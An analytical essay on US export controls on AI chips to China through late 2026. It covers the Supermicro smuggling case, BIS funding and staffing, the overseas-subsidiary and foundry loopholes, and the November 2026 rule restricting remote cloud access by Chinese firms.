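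Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and resigned from the board. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial will not start before March 2027. The case against Liaw remains unproven, but Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that smuggling took place.

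Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company said in August that an internal investigation had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy. Since Liaw's arrest in March, Supermicro has also faced a grand jury subpoena and inquiries from BIS and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024* (Gerut, 2026).

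If the allegations are true, these were not the stupidest smugglers, since they had a director of the manufacturer on their side and a warehouse full of props. Investigators still caught them, but not until March 2026, long after the servers had gone. Allen had warned about this kind of delay. Huge orders from a single Southeast Asian company were visible from 2024, and an agency that acted on suspicion could have asked to see the first servers before Supermicro shipped the rest.

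### BIS's staff, software and money

BIS had few people to ask these questions. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and 9 per cent of them were vacant. More than half the growth went to a new office that protects American communications networks and has little to do with export controls. The division that handles licences had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although the number of applications it processed rose by 53 per cent between 2013 and 2023. Enforcement grew more, from 171 positions to 247.

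In 2023 BIS made 1,509 end-use checks across all the products it controls. The 5,000 chip inspections a year that Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed would have more than quadrupled that total. Allen pointed out in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* that semiconductors are only one of hundreds of technologies BIS polices.

Old software makes the shortage worse. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2023 that BIS analysts could not use US trade data to see where controlled goods were going, because the product categories didn't match. Two years later GAO found that BIS processes licence applications on an unclassified system, sends them to other departments through a classified one, and keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a third. Energy Department officials didn't always know that a report existed. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that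 they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute procedure, which gave them more information.

Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reports that BIS requested $303 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 59 per cent, though CNAS puts the request at $313 million. The House committee's bill offered the full $303 million, but the Senate committee's offered only $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reports. The final bill provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

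| Fiscal year | BIS funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $93 million | 403 |
| 2024 | about $190 million | 585 |
| 2025 | $191 million | |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | |
| 2026, granted | $235 million | |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |

BIS got $44 million of the $112 million increase it wanted. Gerut reports that the money is for enforcement and modernisation, among other things, and that Congress also provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. Taiwan is a sensible place for an officer, given the route of the Supermicro servers and what Burke says he saw there.

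Schneider had been asking for more money for BIS since 2023, when his article with Fist and Heim cited a CSIS recommendation to give it an extra $44.6 million a year for better technology and processes. The increase for 2026 almost exactly matches that figure, but it came three years later, after the job had grown. It is hard to say whether it is enough, partly because BIS has not worked out what it needs. GAO found that BIS's last long-term staffing plan dated from 2016, and that BIS could not document how it arrived at the number of positions it requested each year.

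In August 2025 Schneider raised another possible source of money, asking what would happen if the government's 15 per cent share of H20 sales went to "shore up funding for BIS" or to buy drones for Taiwan. He mentioned a projection of $15 billion in H20 sales a year. The government's share would have been $2.25 billion, nearly twelve times the BIS budget. But an agency funded by a share of the sales it licenses has a reason to approve them, and it loses that income when they stop, as Nvidia's H200 shipments did in November 2026. Heim objected to allowing H20 sales in return for money, which he said "doesn't help you". He would have accepted the sales in return for real security concessions from China.

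### Penalties since 2024

Schneider's complaint about missing penalties is now more out of date than the rest of his critique. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to pay BIS $95 million, in addition to what it owed the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university that the US government believes builds supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The fine settled one of the investigations Schneider had called unresolved. Gerut puts total BIS penalties and forfeitures for semiconductor smuggling to China at nearly $420 million in the 12 months to May 2026, well above the agency's annual budget.

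These sums are large, but still short of the billion-dollar fines Schneider wanted. The Applied Materials fine was twice the value of the $126 million in equipment. Leaving aside prison and lost reputation, a company that makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of illegal sales, and risks a fine of two dollars for each dollar of sales, would still profit on average if the chance of a fine were below 20 per cent. Larger fines can make up for weak detection, which makes Schneider's model attractive for an agency as small as BIS. A billion-dollar fine may still come. CNAS cites a Reuters report from April 2025 that TSMC could have to pay at least that much over the chips it made for Huawei.

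Neither the Cadence nor the Applied Materials penalty was for smuggling AI chips. Fines work on large companies that have assets in the United States and want to keep trading there, but they do little to a shell company that can disappear in a week. The government therefore relies on criminal trials against smugglers.

Those trials are slow, and they depend on a policy that keeps changing. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in a chip-smuggling case in Texas, and within hours Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the judge later postponed the trial indefinitely. Prosecutors maintain that nobody had a licence for the chips when the defendants allegedly shipped them. That is a reasonable legal argument, but a jury may wonder why someone should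 go to prison for selling China a chip that the president has since agreed to let Nvidia sell there.

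## August 2025 to December 2026: cloud access, overseas subsidiaries and third countries

A Chinese firm can rent a chip in Malaysia and use it over the internet, without smuggling it into China. By July 2023, when Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed chip inspections, most Chinese technology firms were already using chips through cloud services. iFlyTek, an AI company that the US had blacklisted over human rights abuses, legally rented controlled Nvidia chips this way.

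Schneider and colleagues still opposed a blanket ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They thought that customers would move to providers outside the United States, which Washington had no workable way to control, and that Chinese cloud companies would fill the gap. An American provider also keeps the chip and can decide whom to serve, whereas a seller loses control of the chip once it ships.

They proposed know-your-customer checks instead, which would require cloud providers to identify customers before serving them. The idea comes from US banking rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The checks would grow stricter with the risk and the amount of compute, so a customer who wanted thousands of controlled chips at once would face the most thorough ones, while most cloud customers would notice nothing. The US would then persuade its allies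 to adopt the same standards.

The authors suggested that if Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad refused to cooperate, the US could attach conditions to the chips they buy. The article gives this only one sentence, but it is close to the method the US adopted in November 2026. It also weakens the authors' case against a ban, since a foreign cloud company that needs Nvidia's chips can't ignore the US government.

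### Renting instead of selling

In August 2025, just after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s to China, Heim argued on ChinaTalk for renting out chips rather than selling them, as owners often do with real estate. Nvidia would still make money, and so would a cloud company such as Microsoft. Chinese customers could connect to data centres in the United States or to the huge cluster planned in the United Arab Emirates. If a customer turned out to have military links, or China "went rogue", the provider would have more leverage than a seller. Heim pointed out that even if a chip is in a Tencent building, nobody outside can tell whether the Chinese military is using it over a network.

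Schneider relayed this argument to Burke in an interview the following week, presenting it as Heim's view of what to do if Washington had already decided to let China have the computing power. The ChinaTalk transcript garbles Heim's name as "Leonard Lerer". In Schneider's summary, Chinese firms would keep using clouds in Singapore and Malaysia, with a little lag, and could train all their models there. Suspicious work would be easier to notice in Malaysia than in western China, and the chips would be easier to turn off in a crisis.

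Burke replied that such a policy would fuel a secondary market inside China. He had said earlier that some buyers want the chips on their own premises because working remotely with a lot of data is slow. That demand is real, but it comes from the ban on sales, and a firm that can rent chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler.

The obvious objection to Heim's argument is that a rented chip trains a Chinese model just as well as one in Shenzhen. The customer can copy the finished model to China and keep it after losing access to the chips. The leverage Heim describes therefore works better against a company that needs chips every day to serve its users than against a lab that has finished training. Renting also doesn't in itself limit the number of chips, and quantity was Heim's main worry about the H20. His argument shows that renting is better than selling, but not that unlimited renting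 is safe.

### The overseas-subsidiary gap

Renting was legal in 2025, but buying through a foreign subsidiary was not supposed to be. In June 2026 Schneider discussed how that ban came into doubt with Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire's account on ChinaTalk has four steps:

1. The US banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the ban to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, so that Tencent, for example, couldn't order through a Malaysian subsidiary.
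2. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions. Because this covered Chinese subsidiaries too, the drafters deleted the separate provision on them as redundant.
3. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. A year later it had not done so.
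4. Some companies eventually took the remaining text literally. Nobody was enforcing the worldwide requirement, and no other provision explicitly stopped them from selling to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. They concluded that they could ship even Blackwell chips without a licence.

BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that such sales did need a licence. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers* (2026) introduces its discussion of the guidance with the words "AI Diffusion Confusion?". BIS maintained that the requirement had applied since 2023, which would mean the guidance only restated the law. McGuire said the Commerce Department had created a loophole and then closed it.

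The disagreement matters to any company that shipped chips in the meantime. If BIS is right, the company broke the law. McGuire thought the sales were "completely valid". BIS can argue that when it dropped the diffusion rule, it also dropped the rule's deletion of the old provision. But it had only announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so a prosecutor would have to explain why a company should have followed a provision that was still missing from the published regulations.

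Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many chips went through the gap. McGuire had heard "a lot of rumors" of shipments but had no numbers, and he said the government wouldn't have any either, because a company that needs no licence doesn't report its sales. He thought Nvidia and AMD had almost certainly not used the gap, since a separate government letter restricted them. The makers of complete servers were in theory free to ship. McGuire did not know whether any had, and wanted Congress to subpoena their records.

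Heim said in August 2025 that ByteDance was building "tons of clusters in Malaysia" and that buyers there could get whatever chips they wanted. Local companies may have owned the chips and legally rented them out, so this isn't evidence that ByteDance used the gap.

Schneider called the episode "just a bureaucratic screwup". He had assumed in May 2025 that a new rule would follow within a week. The US had got nothing from Beijing in return for the gap, and sales through it would also have avoided the 25 per cent fee on licensed sales to China. He blamed the officials in charge, naming Lutnick and Kessler, and didn't think the wider relationship with China excused them.

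McGuire agreed that nobody in the administration had intended the gap, but he thought the problem was broader, because the administration gave export controls little priority and often worked through private "is-informed" letters, which other companies don't see. Better officials might have prevented the mistake Schneider described. McGuire's explanation also accounts for the regulations staying out of date for a year and for a second gap that the May guidance left open.

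### Front companies at the foundry

The second gap concerned foundries such as TSMC, which make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese firm doesn't need to buy Nvidia's chips if a foundry will make equally good ones for it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a foundry due diligence rule to stop front companies from ordering chips for firms like Huawei. A foundry that receives an advanced design must presume it is for a controlled AI chip, unless the designer is on an approved list or the foundry can show otherwise in one of a few permitted ways.

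According to McGuire, this rule had stopped working, although the administration never said it was abandoning it. This is probably because the presumption only matters where an AI chip needs a licence. With the worldwide requirement unenforced, a chip for "some random company in Malaysia" didn't need one. The May guidance stopped Tencent from placing such an order itself, but a Malaysian front company could still send TSMC a design as powerful as a Blackwell. TSMC could make the chip unless it clearly knew that a Chinese company was behind the order. McGuire was describing what the rules allowed and did not accuse TSMC of doing this.

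The November 2026 rule closes the gap in McGuire's example. AI chips now need a licence for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and chip designers there have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires foundries to investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. But Morrison Foerster explain that the tighter procedure depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. A front company that hides its owners could try again from a country not on the list. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, but probably only after someone notices that front companies are using them.

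### The remote access rule

A January 2009 BIS opinion allowed Chinese firms to legally rent chips they couldn't buy, because it held that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that position by regulating the chips rather than the cloud service.

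A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, or about 2,400 A100s, the older chips that Chinese firms were renting in 2023. The A100 figure is close to the "thousands" of chips for which Schneider, Fist and Heim wanted the strictest checks.

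A company can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. A data centre that takes on large Chinese customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

Unlike the blanket ban that the 2023 article opposed, the rule lets small customers keep renting, and BIS will decide on larger ones case by case. If BIS grants many licences, the result will resemble the supervised renting that Heim wanted, but if it refuses nearly all of them, the rule will amount to a ban on large-scale use. These decisions fall to a licensing staff that had barely grown in a decade. The rule also appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States, since nobody exports them.

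The rule largely addresses the worry that customers would move to foreign clouds, because those clouds need American chips too. It is also the first real test of Heim's claim that access is easy to cut off. Washington can't switch off a data centre in Malaysia, but it can deny the operator more chips. That threat is serious for a company that plans to expand, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

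Enforcement depends on what suppliers and operators know about their customers. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A supplier who asked only who owned the building would not have learned that Alibaba was using the chips. The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of shops and social media see, is another difficulty, because a company like ByteDance also trains language models and can use the same chips for both.

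The licence requirement for the five third countries addresses physical smuggling as well as renting. McGuire had called for something like it in June, arguing that China could hardly complain about measures against illegal trade through other countries. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies don't need these licences for their own data centres in the five countries if the exporters file monthly reports. This exemption should help American clouds win business in Southeast Asia, which fits the 2023 article's aim of keeping the US dominant in cloud computing.

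The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule, which the administration stopped enforcing 18 months earlier, so the written regulations match the policy again. But it may start a dispute over whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions on this "contestable", and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have good reason to contest them.

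The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS itself, had written the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. A week before the rule came out, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, having admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The timing suggests that the scandal sped up the rule's release, but Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably been working on it for a while. Schneider does not appear to have published a response on ChinaTalk by early December.

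### What Chinese labs stand to lose

The best evidence of the rule's effect comes from unnamed sources on two Chinese AI labs. The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, and then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the rule could push the release into 2027.

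The rule can't have caused the earlier delay, since it was a week old and existing data centres still had most of their 90 days. One of the sources partly blamed better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made it harder for Chinese labs to use distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. McGuire had told Schneider in June that Chinese access to American models deserved more attention than another argument about chips, and the trouble at Z.AI supports that.

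Moonshot's estimate is a worst-case forecast, and BIS may grant some licences. Even so, the estimate suggests that chips rented abroad matter a great deal to at least one leading lab. It also makes unrestricted renting look like a large loophole in the earlier controls. Schneider counted cloud access on China's side when he gave the Council on Foreign Relations his ratio of 10 or 12 to one, so an effective rule should widen the gap. In the longer term, the rule could also send business to Huawei. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) quotes experts who expect the restrictions to hurt Chinese labs in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chips.

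### Pressure from Congress

In the June episode, Schneider also said he expected tighter controls to come from Congress, because he thought the administration was afraid that China would respond to new measures from the White House by restricting rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need. If Congress acted, he argued, the president could tell Beijing that he had no choice and wouldn't veto the annual defence bill for China's sake. Schneider thought the same would apply to Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which the Biden administration had been anxious not to upset. As precedents, he cited the sanctions on Iran under Obama and the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied trade with the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration.

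McGuire called this a "totally viable approach". The president would only need to let the bills pass, not support them in public. McGuire had heard that Beijing was lobbying hard against one of them, the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to match American controls on chip-making equipment. That suggests Beijing takes Congress seriously as a separate threat. But McGuire wasn't sure the administration would use the opportunity.

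The argument only works if Beijing believes that the president can't stop Congress. Miller had given Schneider a reason to doubt this in August 2025, when he noted that Congress had proposed sanctions on Russia and then withdrawn them at Trump's request. A law also makes it harder for a president to offer relief in return for a concession. After Jackson-Vanik passed, the Soviet Union withdrew from its trade agreement with the United States. In November 2026 the administration introduced the remote access rule without waiting for Congress. This fits McGuire's view that the White House had room to act on third countries, though it doesn't show that the White House would have dared to do the same with direct sales to China.

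By June the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved 18 export control bills in a couple of months, McGuire said, and supporters hoped to put several into the defence bill. He expected some to get in but couldn't tell whether they would be major ones. He thought the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China, would have the largest effects, followed by the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

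The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to control remote use of a chip as well as its export. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes congressional interest in restricting cloud access as already growing in January 2026. The November rule has since covered part of what the bill would, but only by controlling chip exports, so the bill could still matter for Chinese customers of data centres inside the United States. It would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling chip rental than the rule, which departs from the agency's own opinions. In early December it was still unclear whether the bill would become law, as Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill.
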